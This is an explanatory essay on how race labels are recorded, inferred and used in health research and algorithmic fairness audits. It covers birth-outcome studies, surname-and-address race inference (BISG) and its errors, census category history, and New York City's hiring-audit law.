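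*Birth outcomes among Arab Americans in Michigan* (2008) repeated the comparison, using births in the six months after the attacks and the same six months a year before. It found no change in low birth weight or preterm birth, whether Arab Americans were identified by name, as in Lauderdale's study, or by the ancestry that parents reported. Michigan's large, long-established Arab American community might have protected expectant mothers, but that is a guess made after seeing both results and deserves little weight. The California finding is suggestive, but the most obvious test, repeating the comparison in another state, did not support it.

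Lauderdale's study also shows how a category scheme can hide an effect. Dallo et al. point out that researchers often miss Arab American women because official statistics classify them as non-Hispanic White. A comparison of California births by the usual race labels would have mixed these women into a far larger group and very probably shown no change. Lauderdale could look for a change only because she identified the women by their names.

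The second event was an immigration raid on a meat-processing plant in Postville, Iowa, in May 2008. According to the University of Michigan, 900 federal agents arrested about 400 workers, taking "almost everyone they encountered who looked Latino". In *Change in birth outcomes among infants born to Latina mothers* (2017), Nicole Novak, Arline Geronimus and Aresha Martinez-Cardoso examined 52,344 Iowa births, comparing those in the 37 weeks after the raid with those in the same 37 weeks a year earlier. Latina mothers' risk of having a low-birth-weight baby was 24% higher after the raid, while White mothers' risk did not change.

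The rise appeared among US-born Latinas as well as immigrants, even though the government could not deport the US-born mothers. They may have feared for relatives, or felt that they too looked Latino to the agents. Still, the 95% confidence interval for the change in risk ran from a 2% fall to a 57% rise, so chance alone could explain the result. The period after the raid also included the financial crisis of autumn 2008. If the crisis hit Latino families in Iowa harder than White ones, the comparison with White mothers would not have removed its effect.

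Studies of immigration policy give the Postville result some support:

- **North Carolina:** Tome, Rangel and colleagues (2021), in *Heightened immigration enforcement impacts US citizens’ birth outcomes*, studied a programme under which local authorities helped to enforce immigration law. They compared the change among exposed families with the change among similar immigrants in counties that had not joined and among US-born parents. Birth weight fell by an estimated 59 grams, with a confidence interval of 34 to 84.
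- **Arizona:** A study of 1.5 million births, summarised in the review *Structural interventions that affect racial inequities*, found a fall of 15 grams among babies whose immigrant Latina mothers were pregnant when the state passed a strict immigration law in 2010.
- **The 2017 travel ban:** Columbia Mailman School, a school of public health, reported that the odds of preterm birth rose by nearly 7% among women from the Middle Eastern and North African countries on the list.

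Tome and colleagues also found that women in North Carolina started prenatal care later and had less of it. Fear may have harmed babies partly by keeping their mothers away from clinics, a different mechanism from stress hormones. Average losses of 15 or 59 grams are small next to a typical birth weight of over 3,000 grams. But a small average can include larger losses among a few babies, and in Iowa the change was mainly among the lightest 5%.

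Legal status and race are hard to separate in all these studies. Gutierrez and Dollar (2023), in *Birth and prenatal care outcomes of Latina mothers in the Trump era*, found that outcomes worsened during Donald Trump's rise among immigrants from Mexico and Central America, but not among mothers from Puerto Rico, Cuba or South America. Puerto Ricans are US citizens, so this pattern fits fear of deportation better than general hostility to Latinos. Yet outcomes also worsened among US-born Latinas, who are citizens too. A simple comparison over several years can't show which explanation is right, because many other things changed at the same time.

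### Do Black newborns survive more often with Black doctors?

One of the best-known findings on unequal care has not held up well. In *Physician-patient racial concordance and disparities in birthing mortality for newborns* (2020), Brad Greenwood and colleagues examined Florida hospital records from 1992 to 2015. The death rate for White babies was 0.3% whatever their doctor's race. For Black babies, it was 0.9% with White doctors and 0.4% with Black doctors. When the researchers adjusted for insurance, hospital, individual doctor and the 65 most common diagnoses, the benefit of having a Black doctor shrank to 0.13 percentage points, still about a sixth of Black newborns' average death rate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson mentioned the study in her 2023 dissent when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

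Borjas and VerBruggen (2024), in *Physician–patient racial concordance and newborn mortality*, obtained the same data and reproduced the result. They then noticed that the 65 diagnoses left out birth weights under 1,500 grams. Babies this small are rare, but in 2007 they accounted for 81% of deaths among Black newborns. Hospitals record the condition under 30 separate codes, and none was common enough to make the list.

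The omission mattered because White doctors treated more of these babies. Of the Black newborns in their care, 3.4% had a very low birth weight, compared with 1.4% of those in the care of Black doctors. Among White newborns, the doctor's race made little difference to how common the condition was. The resulting bias is roughly

bias = extra risk of death from very low weight × difference in how common it is

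In the sample, 0.8% of Black newborns died. If 81% of the deaths were among the 3.3% of Black babies with a very low birth weight, the national figure for 2007, then about one in five of those babies died. The bias would be about −0.4 percentage points, or 0.2 × (1.4% − 3.4%), which is most of the raw difference of 0.49 points between Black and White doctors.

When Borjas and VerBruggen replaced the 65 diagnoses with a single variable for very low birth weight and kept the other adjustments, the benefit fell from 0.13 points to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant. This removes the reason for believing in a large effect, but the data are still compatible with a benefit of up to about 0.1 points, so a doctor's race could still matter. Adjusting for birth weight is safer here than adjusting for income is in studies of discrimination, because these doctors took over after the birth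 and could not have changed the baby's weight.

None of this changes the fact that 3.3% of Black newborns, but only 1.2% of White newborns, had a very low birth weight in 2007. If racism contributes to newborn deaths, much of the harm probably occurs before birth, as the studies of raids and enforcement suggest. The dispute also depended on a race label that few readers noticed. Greenwood's team looked up photographs of the doctors online to determine their race, so the study recorded what race the researchers took them to be.

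### Does health depend on how other people see someone?

If racism harms health through discrimination, the race that others perceive should matter as well as the race a person reports. For example, two sisters may both identify as Black, but strangers may usually take one of them to be White. A shop guard or letting agent will probably treat them differently, even though they have the same parents and report the same race.

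Socially assigned race is the race that other people take someone to be. Surveys usually measure it with the question "How do other people usually classify you in this country?" In other studies, the interviewer classifies the person. *Socially-assigned race and health* (White, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) reviews 18 studies of how it relates to health, 12 of them from the United States and four from New Zealand. The largest used answers from 113,212 Americans about discrimination in health care. Another, in Nashville, had interviewers rate the skin tone of 1,186 people and compared the ratings with allostatic load, the wear on the body from chronic stress. Most of the studies found poorer health among people whom others saw as members of a disadvantaged group, but some found no link.

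This evidence bears more directly on discrimination than a comparison of ordinary race labels does, because it can distinguish between people who identify the same way. It is not conclusive, because most of the studies questioned people only once and the review did not grade their quality. The usual question also asks people how they believe others see them, and a recent experience of discrimination may change their answer. The evidence does not fully rule out ancestry as an explanation either, since people with darker skin may differ genetically from lighter-skinned people in the same group. Comparing the sisters would be a better test than comparing strangers, because siblings share a family background and, on average, much of their DNA.

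### What does a race label in health data stand for?

Burnett-Bowie and Bachmann argue that race does not itself put anyone at risk of illness and only stands in for exposure to racism. Many people who work with medical data take a more complicated view. Jain and colleagues analysed the 42 responses to a US health agency's request for views on race in clinical algorithms and found no standard definition of race. Some respondents took it to represent structural racism. One professional organisation thought it probably combined genetic, economic and environmental factors with access to care, and another argued that people cluster genetically into groups that match the usual racial categories.

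The evidence supports a more limited version of the proxy claim, that a race label can carry information about pollution, stress, poverty or poor care that the rest of a dataset lacks. But the label is a crude substitute for measuring those things. It puts a Nigerian-born engineer in the same category as a woman whose family has lived in Mississippi for two centuries, and it may classify a woman with an Arabic name as White.

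The social conditions associated with a race label also vary by time and place. A Latina mother in Iowa had the same race label in the spring of 2008 as she had that autumn, but the raid may have changed the pregnancy risks associated with it. In Washington, the gap in life expectancy between Black and White residents grew over two decades while the national gap shrank. An auditor's finding that a hospital's Black patients are sicker therefore applies to those patients in that place and period. To apply it to another city, or to the same city ten years later, the auditor would need evidence that the label is associated with the same social conditions.

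## What does a race label record, and who assigned it?

A race label may record a person's own answer, an observer's impression or a statistical guess. An auditor needs to know which, because each measures something different and suits different questions about harm.

### The dimensions of race

The sociologist Wendy Roth separated the various measurements that researchers call "race" and named them dimensions of race. Hanna and colleagues adapted her list for research on algorithmic fairness:

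| Dimension | What it is | Usual way to record it | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | How people describe their own race, in their own words | Open question | Voting, social networks, attitudes |
| Self-classified race | The category people tick on a form with fixed options | Closed question | Population change, births and deaths, rates of illness |
| Observed race, by appearance | What others take someone to be on sight | An interviewer decides at first glance | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
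| Observed race, by interaction | What others take someone to be after hearing an accent or learning a surname | An interviewer decides after a conversation | Discrimination at work and in housing |
| Reflected race | What people believe others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Visible traits such as skin tone and hair texture | An interviewer's rating, or a measurement | Much the same harms as observed race |

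The right race label for an audit depends on how the harm happens. For discrimination by shop guards, the right label is observed race, meaning the race the guards take a shopper to be. Suppose guards stop 30% of the shoppers they see as Black and 10% of everyone else. If they see one in five self-classified Black shoppers as another race, an audit that uses self-classified race will find a stop rate of 26% for Black shoppers (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10%), which understates how often guards stop the people they see as Black.

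Self-classified race is usually a better choice than an observer's judgement for calculating a racial group's disease rate. The rate is the number of patients in the group divided by the group's population, which comes from the census. The US census switched in 1960 from interviewers' judgements to people's own answers. If a hospital recorded its patients' race by a nurse's impression, the patient count and the population count would be based on different definitions of race.

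Self-reported race can also change. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which people's self-identification responded to their arrest records and class position, so an audit of policing software can't assume that self-reported labels are independent of the outcome it examines. Observed race varies with the observer. Reflected race, which most of the health surveys on "socially assigned" race used, varies with people's own experiences. Phenotype doesn't require a list of categories, which is one reason some auditors use skin tone instead of race.

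### One woman, several labels

Rosa Morales, an invented example, grew up in North Carolina with Mexican parents and took the surname Miller when she married a White man. If an interviewer asks an open question about her race, she says "Mexican American". On a form with fixed options, she ticks Hispanic. She has light skin, and a police officer who sees her drive past assumes she is White. A landlord who speaks to her on the phone hears an accent and assumes she is Hispanic. She thinks most people see her as Hispanic, because she remembers calls like that one better than the times when nothing happened.

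A Hispanic woman's medical record lists her as White because her clinic's form has no box for Hispanic. A bank that has never asked her race uses a statistical program to estimate it from her name and address, and the result is "probably White".

Only the clinic's label looks like a plain mistake. White may be the most useful label for her in an audit of traffic stops, since the officer saw her as White, but it would be the wrong label in an audit of phone calls to landlords. If the bank unfairly rejected Hispanic applicants, an audit based on the program's labels would count her rejection among those of White applicants, making the bank look fairer than it was.

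### How often do records match people's own answers?

The largest recent comparison, *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026), linked the primary care records of 5.86 million American patients to the race and ethnicity the Census Bureau held for them. The medical record had no race for 19.3% of the patients. Among the 4.7 million with a label in both sources, the labels disagreed for 8.0%.

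That average combines very different rates across groups. Based on the published counts, among patients with a label in both sources, the medical record differed from the census for under 2% of White patients, about 14% of Asian patients and 43% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. Only 0.5% of people listed as multiracial in at least one source were listed that way in both.

Much of the mismatch between medical records and census data seems to come from the design of forms. About 125,000 patients had one race in the medical record and several in the census, and 86% of them attended large practices that had recorded no multiracial patients. Those practices probably offered no way to choose two races. Ten practices out of 1,290 accounted for 28% of the patients who were Hispanic in the census but not in their medical records. The errors mostly undercounted non-White patients, who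 made up 21.9% of the total in medical records and 27.4% in the census data.

For small groups, whether a health gap is visible can depend on the source of the race labels. Using the labels in medical records, Ouyang and colleagues found type 2 diabetes in 13.7% of Pacific Islander patients and 12.4% of White patients, a difference that chance could explain. Using census labels, they found it in 17.0% and 11.5%, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. Part of the change came from patients whose medical records listed no race, whom an analyst with only those records would have had to exclude. Among these patients, Pacific Islanders had diabetes nearly twice as often as White patients.

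A person's race label can differ from one census or survey to the next. Among people who answered both the 2020 census and the Census Bureau's American Community Survey within about two years of it, 5.1% had different labels in the two. Among those who answered more than one census between 2000 and 2020, 7.2% had labels that differed. The reasons include that some people changed their minds, some faced a redesigned question, and in many homes one person fills in the form for everybody. No source is a perfect standard, so an error rate measured against census labels partly reflects inconsistencies in those labels.

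Other records are less reliable, especially when someone other than the person described assigns the label. Ouyang and colleagues cite a comparison of criminal justice records with census data, in which the race labels disagreed for 10% of state prison records and 17% of court records. Justice agency staff often assign the race in such records.

Children depend on adults to report their race. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared the records of three health systems with the answers of 4,333 parents and guardians. At the first stage of matching, apparently the strictest, 41% to 78% of records did not match the adult's answer. By the third stage, the mismatch had fallen to about one child in five in one system and one in nine in the other two. *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record* found that 42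 of 561 children at a Kansas City children's hospital had survey answers that included American Indian or Alaska Native, while the hospital's records showed six.

The quality of race labels can vary within one organisation, depending on a person's relationship to it. *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* measured agreement between US military health records and a questionnaire using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 for serving and retired personnel but 0.16 for their dependants, with missing labels counted as a separate category. The records correctly identified only 13% of Hispanic dependants. An auditor who checked only the labels of serving and retired personnel would greatly overestimate the accuracy of their dependants' labels.

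Records also tend to miss members of a minority far more often than they wrongly include other people. According to research cited in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, medical records correctly showed whether a patient was Black for 70.9% of patients who reported being Black and 98.8% of those who did not.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

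Often there is no recorded race label. US law generally bars lenders from asking applicants for their race, except for mortgages, where lenders must collect it. Regulators who suspect discrimination in car loans therefore have to infer borrowers' race. Their standard tool is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. Regulators have used it to support a $98 million fine against a large car lender.

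For a person with a given surname who lives in a given place,

P(race | surname, place) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to each race, which the Census Bureau publishes for common surnames. The second is the share of each racial group, across the whole country, that lives in this particular place. Take a surname whose holders are 50% Black, 45% White and 5% other, and a person who lives in a small census area called a tract:

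| Race | From the surname | Share of the group living in the tract | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.78 |
| White | 0.45 | 0.00005 | 0.0000225 | 0.18 |
| Other | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.0001275, and dividing each product by that total gives the probability in the last column. The surname alone gives similar probabilities for Black and White. The address makes Black much more probable, because a Black American is four times as likely as a White American to live in this tract. If the same person moved to a tract where those two shares were reversed, the probability of being Black would drop to 0.21 and the probability of being White would rise to 0.75, even though the person's race had not changed.

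The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, call this assumption strong and often implausible, because relatives who share a surname may live near each other. A common extension adds first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

Xin and colleagues tested this extended version on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They gave each voter the label with the highest probability. Their counts allow two different measures of accuracy:

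| Race | Of voters who report this race, share given this label | Of voters given this label, share who report this race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

The method labeled nearly a third of Black voters as White. If a company reported only the overall accuracy, about 81%, the figure would be true but would give a poor idea of how the method performs for the groups that an audit is usually about.

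Rosa Miller's case is common. In *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, Dasanaike (2026) checked the software against voter files from the six southern states that record self-reported race. It correctly labelled 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women, and 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women. To test whether married names were responsible, Dasanaike recovered women's earlier surnames from old North Carolina files. Among Hispanic women who lived with a man of another race and now shared his surname, the software got 10.9% right with the current surname and 50.6% with the earlier one. Among Asian women, the figure rose from 13.5% to 40.1%. When the partner was of the same race, the earlier surname did no better than the current one, which is good evidence that the name itself caused most of the drop in accuracy. Married names don't explain the whole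 gap between Asian men and women, which shrank from 9.6 points to 4.9 when women with such surnames were left out.

The ethnicity a surname suggests also varies by place. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) had a language model list surnames typical of each group, so that researchers could infer ethnicity in countries that publish no surname tables. The Asian list included Lee, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The method therefore uses the lists only as clues and estimates the probabilities linking surnames to groups from where the names and groups are found. In tests on voter files and historical census records, it was about as accurate as using the census surname tables. Researchers will be able to use it to infer many more categories than the US government recognises, including religious sects in Lebanon.

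### Why the likeliest label distorts a gap

Once an auditor has the probabilities, the easiest next step is to give each person the most likely label and treat it as known. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can produce large errors. In its example, a lender has 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood and 100 from a poor one. Group A, the advantaged group, makes up 70% of the rich neighbourhood and 30% of the poor one, and everyone else belongs to group B. The lender approves everyone from the rich neighbourhood and nobody from the poor one. It therefore approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 40 percentage points.

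An auditor who has only addresses will label everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B. The estimated approval rates are then 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. The auditor has counted the 30 approved members of group B as A and the 30 rejected members of group A as B. This mislabelling exaggerates the gap because address determined both the label and the loan decision.

Mislabelling can also have the opposite effect. Chasalow and colleagues proved that, with two groups in a single area,

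estimated gap = true gap × (1 − error rate among people labelled A − error rate among people labelled B)

If 20% of the people with one label and 10% of those with the other are mislabelled, a 10-point gap between the groups will appear as 7 points. Each labelled group includes some members of the other, which brings their averages closer together. The formula assumes that the probabilities are exact and that, once race and place are known, a person's name has no further connection to the outcome. Errors within an area therefore tend to hide disparities, while errors that follow differences between areas can inflate them.

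Xin and colleagues saw both effects in one dataset. They matched their North Carolina voters to average car insurance prices for each postcode, age group and sex. Based on self-reported race, Black voters faced prices about $2.66 a month higher than White voters. If mislabelling had only mixed the groups, it would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the estimate from inferred race was $3.42. The software is more likely to miss Black voters who live in mostly White areas, which probably left the more expensive postcodes overrepresented among the people it labelled Black. For Hispanic voters, however, the inferred labels slightly reduced the gap, from $3.55 to $3.32. An auditor without self-reports could not have known which estimates were too high and which were too low.

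Insurance regulators may soon rely on estimates of race. Xin and colleagues note that Colorado's draft testing rules and New York's guidance to insurers both include the possibility of inferring race when insurers don't have data on it.

### What does weighting by probability assume?

An auditor can avoid choosing a label by letting each person count partly towards every group. Someone with a 0.78 probability of being Black and 0.18 of being White adds 0.78 of a person to the Black average and 0.18 to the White one:

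group average = sum of (probability of belonging to the group × outcome) ÷ sum of the probabilities

Adding up each person's race probabilities works well for estimating how many people belong to each group. In the Florida voter file, Chasalow and colleagues found that assigning each voter the likeliest race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points, compared with voters' own answers, while adding up the probabilities understated it by 1.4 points.

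Weighting compares outcomes correctly if, among people with the same surname and address, race has no connection with the outcome. This condition matters in an audit because an unfair lender may well treat neighbours of different races differently. The table below applies both methods to three lending policies in the two neighbourhoods. Chen and colleagues devised the first two policies, and the third reverses the favouritism in the second.

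| Lending policy | True gap | Gap with likeliest label | Gap with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the neighbourhood's income matters | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lender favours group B by 10 points in each neighbourhood | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Lender favours group A by 20 points in each neighbourhood | 36 | 48 | 19 |

In the third policy, the lender discriminates against group B, approving 80% of group A and 60% of group B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poor one. Weighting measures the gap exactly when the lender ignores race, but it misses almost half the gap under this policy. It assigns each neighbourhood's average approval rate to both groups, so it can't detect that one group did worse than the other within the same neighbourhood.

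More data doesn't help either. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) points out that, under realistic assumptions, neither method's estimate approaches the true gap as the sample grows, so even a bank with ten million customers would get a very precise but wrong answer.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relied on the same assumption in *Mind the Gaps*, an audit of software that predicts where phone users will go next. They had the home areas of 4.9 million Texans but no names, so they assumed that the predictions were equally accurate for every race within an area. With postcode-sized areas, the software was right for 39.0% of White users and 33.5% of Black users. With counties, the figures were 38.3% and 35.1%. The predictions were the same, but using larger areas shrank the gap from 5.5 points to 3.2.

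A newer method, BIRDiE, assumes instead that surname has no connection with the outcome once race and place are known. This allows neighbours of different races to be treated differently, which makes the method more suitable for finding discrimination. The assumption would fail if an employer reacted to the surname itself. It can also fail when people take a partner's surname. Asian women who have taken the surname of a partner of another race differ politically from other Asian women, and Dasanaike found that this made BIRDiE show a difference in party support between Asian men and women nearly twice as large as the real one.

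Outside auditors sometimes can't use either correction. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, studied tests in which an auditor runs two job advertisements at the same time for the same audience and compares who sees them. The platform reports only totals, so the auditor can't attach a probability to each viewer. If some people in the supposedly Black audience are not Black, the measured difference between the two advertisements shrinks, and the auditor may miss a real bias. The researchers correct for this by measuring the inference errors in a population whose race is known and adjusting the totals. In simulations, the adjustment revealed biases that the unadjusted test missed.

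### How does LinkedIn measure race without labelling anyone?

LinkedIn knows the race of about 6% of its American members, who volunteered it in a survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the company audits its ranking systems for the other members. The auditing system, called PPRE, uses weighting and never assigns a member to a single race.

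One team calculates each member's race probabilities from surname and postcode area. It randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so that nobody can be certain a particular answer is genuine, then combines the answers with the probabilities. A second team runs the product under test and holds its results. The teams match their records using member numbers that both have encrypted, then delete the numbers. The encryption scheme allows addition and multiplication by known numbers, so the first team can multiply each encrypted result by a race probability and add up the products without being able to read the results. The second team decrypts only the group totals. Afterwards the system deletes all the individual data.

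LinkedIn has published results for two systems and found little bias in either. The first ranks members, and the test grouped Black, Hispanic and Native American members together and compared them with everyone else. The second recommends items to members, and its quality was statistically indistinguishable across six racial groups. But all six groups scored less than 80% of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues suspect this is because they had to exclude people outside the United States and in states with stricter privacy laws.

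The privacy design is impressive, but the published tests, though reassuring, can't rule out a moderate disparity. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap, and two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. Weighting would also tend to understate any disadvantage that Black members had relative to White members with similar surnames in the same area. The company tested the encrypted calculation on artificial data and checked its race probabilities against the survey, but members who answered the survey may not resemble those who didn't.

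### Labels that software assigns to photographs

Pictures collected from the internet usually come with no name or address, and no way to ask the people in them their race. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to label the people in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images that developers use to train image models. One program drew boxes around people, and the team discarded boxes too small to judge, which left almost 200 million. A second program gave each person one of seven labels (Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian or White) or marked them as unclear.

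To train the second program, a classifier, the team searched captions for words connected with each category and used three AI models to label a sample of the matching pictures. It kept only the pictures on which all three models agreed with one another and with the caption search, and trained the classifier on part of this set. The classifier's accuracy on the rest was 87.4%, but this measures only how often it agreed with the three models on pictures easy enough for all of them to label the same way.

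Two human annotators labelled 648 images as a check on the classifier. Their agreement with each other gave a kappa of 0.654, and the classifier's agreement with them averaged 0.638, so the classifier did nearly as well as a second human. But the annotators often disagreed about who was White, Hispanic or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. Better software can't remove this uncertainty, because the annotators' labels were supposed to be the correct answers.

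These labels record observed race, based on appearance, as Girrbach and colleagues note. They warn that the people pictured may identify differently. Observed race is a sensible choice for studying what an image model could pick up from its training data, because such a model learns from how people look and what the captions say about them. They found that people who looked Black or Middle Eastern appeared alongside crime-related content more often than expected. The same labels would be a poor basis for estimating how many Hispanic people are in the collection, since many of them, like Rosa Miller, might not look Hispanic to the classifier.

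### Can a guess be valid for a group and wrong for a person?

Many people who accept these group statistics would object to software that told Rosa Miller she was White. Dong and Wang (2026) defend this combination of views in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*. They write about gender but say that many of their arguments may apply to race.

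They separate validity from legitimacy. A measurement is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. A prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. By this test they consider all gender prediction illegitimate to some degree, though it can still be valid for some purposes. They reserve "imputation" for predictions used only to describe or audit a system, drawing conclusions about groups. If a recruiter guesses applicants' gender from their first names and favours the men, an audit needs to capture the recruiter's guesses. Dong and Wang suggest building tools to capture these guesses from surveys of recruiters, because a recruiter's impression of a name is not the same as the applicant's identity.

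The point about validity applies readily to race because it matches the distinction between observed and self-classified race. It also shows a problem with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the race people would tick on a census form. A landlord or loan officer may have taken them to be a different race.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to transfer to race because it rests on the idea that people have authority over their own gender. Some philosophers of race make membership depend on ancestry, or on how a society treats a person, and on those accounts people can be mistaken about their own race. But software can still harm people by labelling them, whatever the right account of race is. The label may be wrong, someone may use it to discriminate, and the person labelled may never learn that it exists.

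Dong and Wang think imputation is justified only if it is valid, the audit brings a benefit that nobody could reasonably get another way (such as by linking the data to people's own answers), and the auditor limits the harm. They note that advertisers could use BISG, which researchers developed to study unequal health care, to target individuals by race. The formula is the same for both uses, so the protection has to come from what the auditor does with the probabilities afterwards, such as deleting them, as LinkedIn does.

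## Where do the categories come from, and which ones does the law require?

American auditors seldom invent their own racial categories. The categories are usually already in the data, because the employer, clinic or bank copied them from a government form. Most of those forms follow a single federal standard, which dates from 1977, but the government has sorted people by race since the first census.

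### From the census taker's judgement to a federal list

According to *Counting Race* (Mandapat, 2025), the categories in the first census, in 1790, included free white males, free white females, all other free persons and slaves. The distinction between free and enslaved people mattered politically because the Constitution counted only three-fifths of the enslaved population in allocating seats in Congress. Later categories reflected the concerns of their time. The 1890 census instructed its staff to identify "quadroons" (people with one Black grandparent) and "octoroons" (people with one Black great-grandparent). From 1920 to 1940, the census classified people from India as "Hindu" by race, whatever their religion. It added "Mexican" as a race in 1930 and dropped it by 1940, after Mexican Americans and the Mexican government protested.

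For most of this time, census takers decided people's race. *The Intersectionality Between Bi and Multiracial College Students’ Self-identification and Their Behaviors* describes the "one-drop" rule, under which anyone with any Black ancestry had to be classified as Black. In 1960 the Census Bureau mailed forms to households, and people began to enter their own race. The data changed from observed race to self-classified race under the same column heading.

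Other federal agencies kept lists of their own until 1977, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal statistics, issued Directive 15. OMB (2023) recounts that it wanted agencies to record race consistently, largely because they had civil rights laws to enforce. Fairness audits therefore use the categories for something close to their original purpose. OMB has revised the list twice:

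| Standard | Races | Hispanic or Latino | More than one race? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | An ethnicity | No |
| 1997 | American Indian or Alaska Native; Asian; Black or African American; Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander; White | An ethnicity | Yes |
| 2024 | The five from 1997, plus Middle Eastern or North African | A category in the same question | Yes |

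Under the 1977 standard, a man with an Egyptian mother and an African American father had to choose between White and Black, because people from the Middle East and North Africa were counted as White. From 1997 he could choose both White and Black, and a summary table would probably put him under "two or more races". Under the 2024 standard, he is classified as both "Middle Eastern or North African" and "Black".

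Small changes in procedure can affect racial counts as much as new categories do. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the number of Americans with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, and that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of the rise to better question design, coding and processing. According to *Mental health and Multiracial/ethnic adults in the United States*, the bureau's yearly survey put the multiracial share at 3.5% in 2019 and 12.6% in 2021, a rise too fast to come from population change alone. An auditor who compared a company's "two or more races" applicants with the national figure in each of those years would have been using two benchmarks that were measured differently but had the same name.

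### The 2024 categories are still mostly on paper

The 2024 revision was meant to address two old complaints. Many Hispanic people could not find a race on the form that suited them, and Middle Eastern people were counted as White, as the women with Arabic names were in California's birth statistics. In November 2024 the Census Bureau (2024) still planned to use the combined question in both the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey, and the 2030 census.

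OMB first gave agencies until March 2029 to comply, then pushed its deadlines back. The Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025) describes an experiment, planned to start in November 2025, that would compare answers under the 1997 and 2024 standards in the government's monthly employment survey. Schneider wrote in *Millions wouldn’t be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn’t be gathered* (September 2026) that the administration had "dragged its feet" over the change. Most of the data auditors see will therefore follow the 1997 categories for some years.

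Researchers keep using the older list even when they dislike it. *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records*, a pooled analysis of child health studies, moved 33 participants from "other race" to White because those participants had written answers such as "Lebanese", even though it calls the federal practice of counting such people as White inappropriate. It also cites a California law requiring state agencies to record the major Asian and Pacific Islander groups separately, including Hmong, Cambodian and Samoan. A company audited in California may therefore have to work with broad federal labels while state agencies record much finer ones.

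### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, gives auditors the clearest legal instruction. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

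The law takes its seven race and ethnicity categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the race and sex of their workers to the EEOC, the federal employment regulator. They are Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. Anyone who is Hispanic counts only as Hispanic, so a Black Dominican applicant is not counted in the Black group, even if the recruiter saw him as Black.

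The auditor must calculate impact ratios (each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate) for the sexes, the seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

Comparing combinations of race and sex can reveal a gap that doesn't show up when each is compared separately. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and a tool selects 50 White men, 30 White women, 30 Black men and 50 Black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do Black and White applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1. But the rate for White women and Black men is 30%, compared with 50% for the other two groups, a ratio of 0.6.

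Having fourteen groups also means that some are very small. The city lets the auditor leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary explains why and still gives the group's size and selection rate. A minimum number of people would have worked better than a percentage. If a vendor pools records on two million applicants, a group of 38,000 falls below 2%, though that is plenty for a precise estimate. If an employer has 150 applicants, a group of four Native Americans is above 2%. If the tool selects three of those four, the auditor must compare every other group with their 75% rate, and a White selection rate of 40% gives an impact ratio of 0.53.

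Applicants who decline to state their race go into an unknown category. The summary must report how many there are, but it need not show how the tool treated them. This could hide large disparities, as the diabetes gap among patients with no recorded race showed. The auditor also may not infer these applicants' race, because the city's guidance rules out imputed or inferred data. That rule avoids the errors of surname methods but leaves more applicants in the unknown category.

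Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 must publish the figure. The law does not forbid using the tool, though other anti-discrimination laws might.

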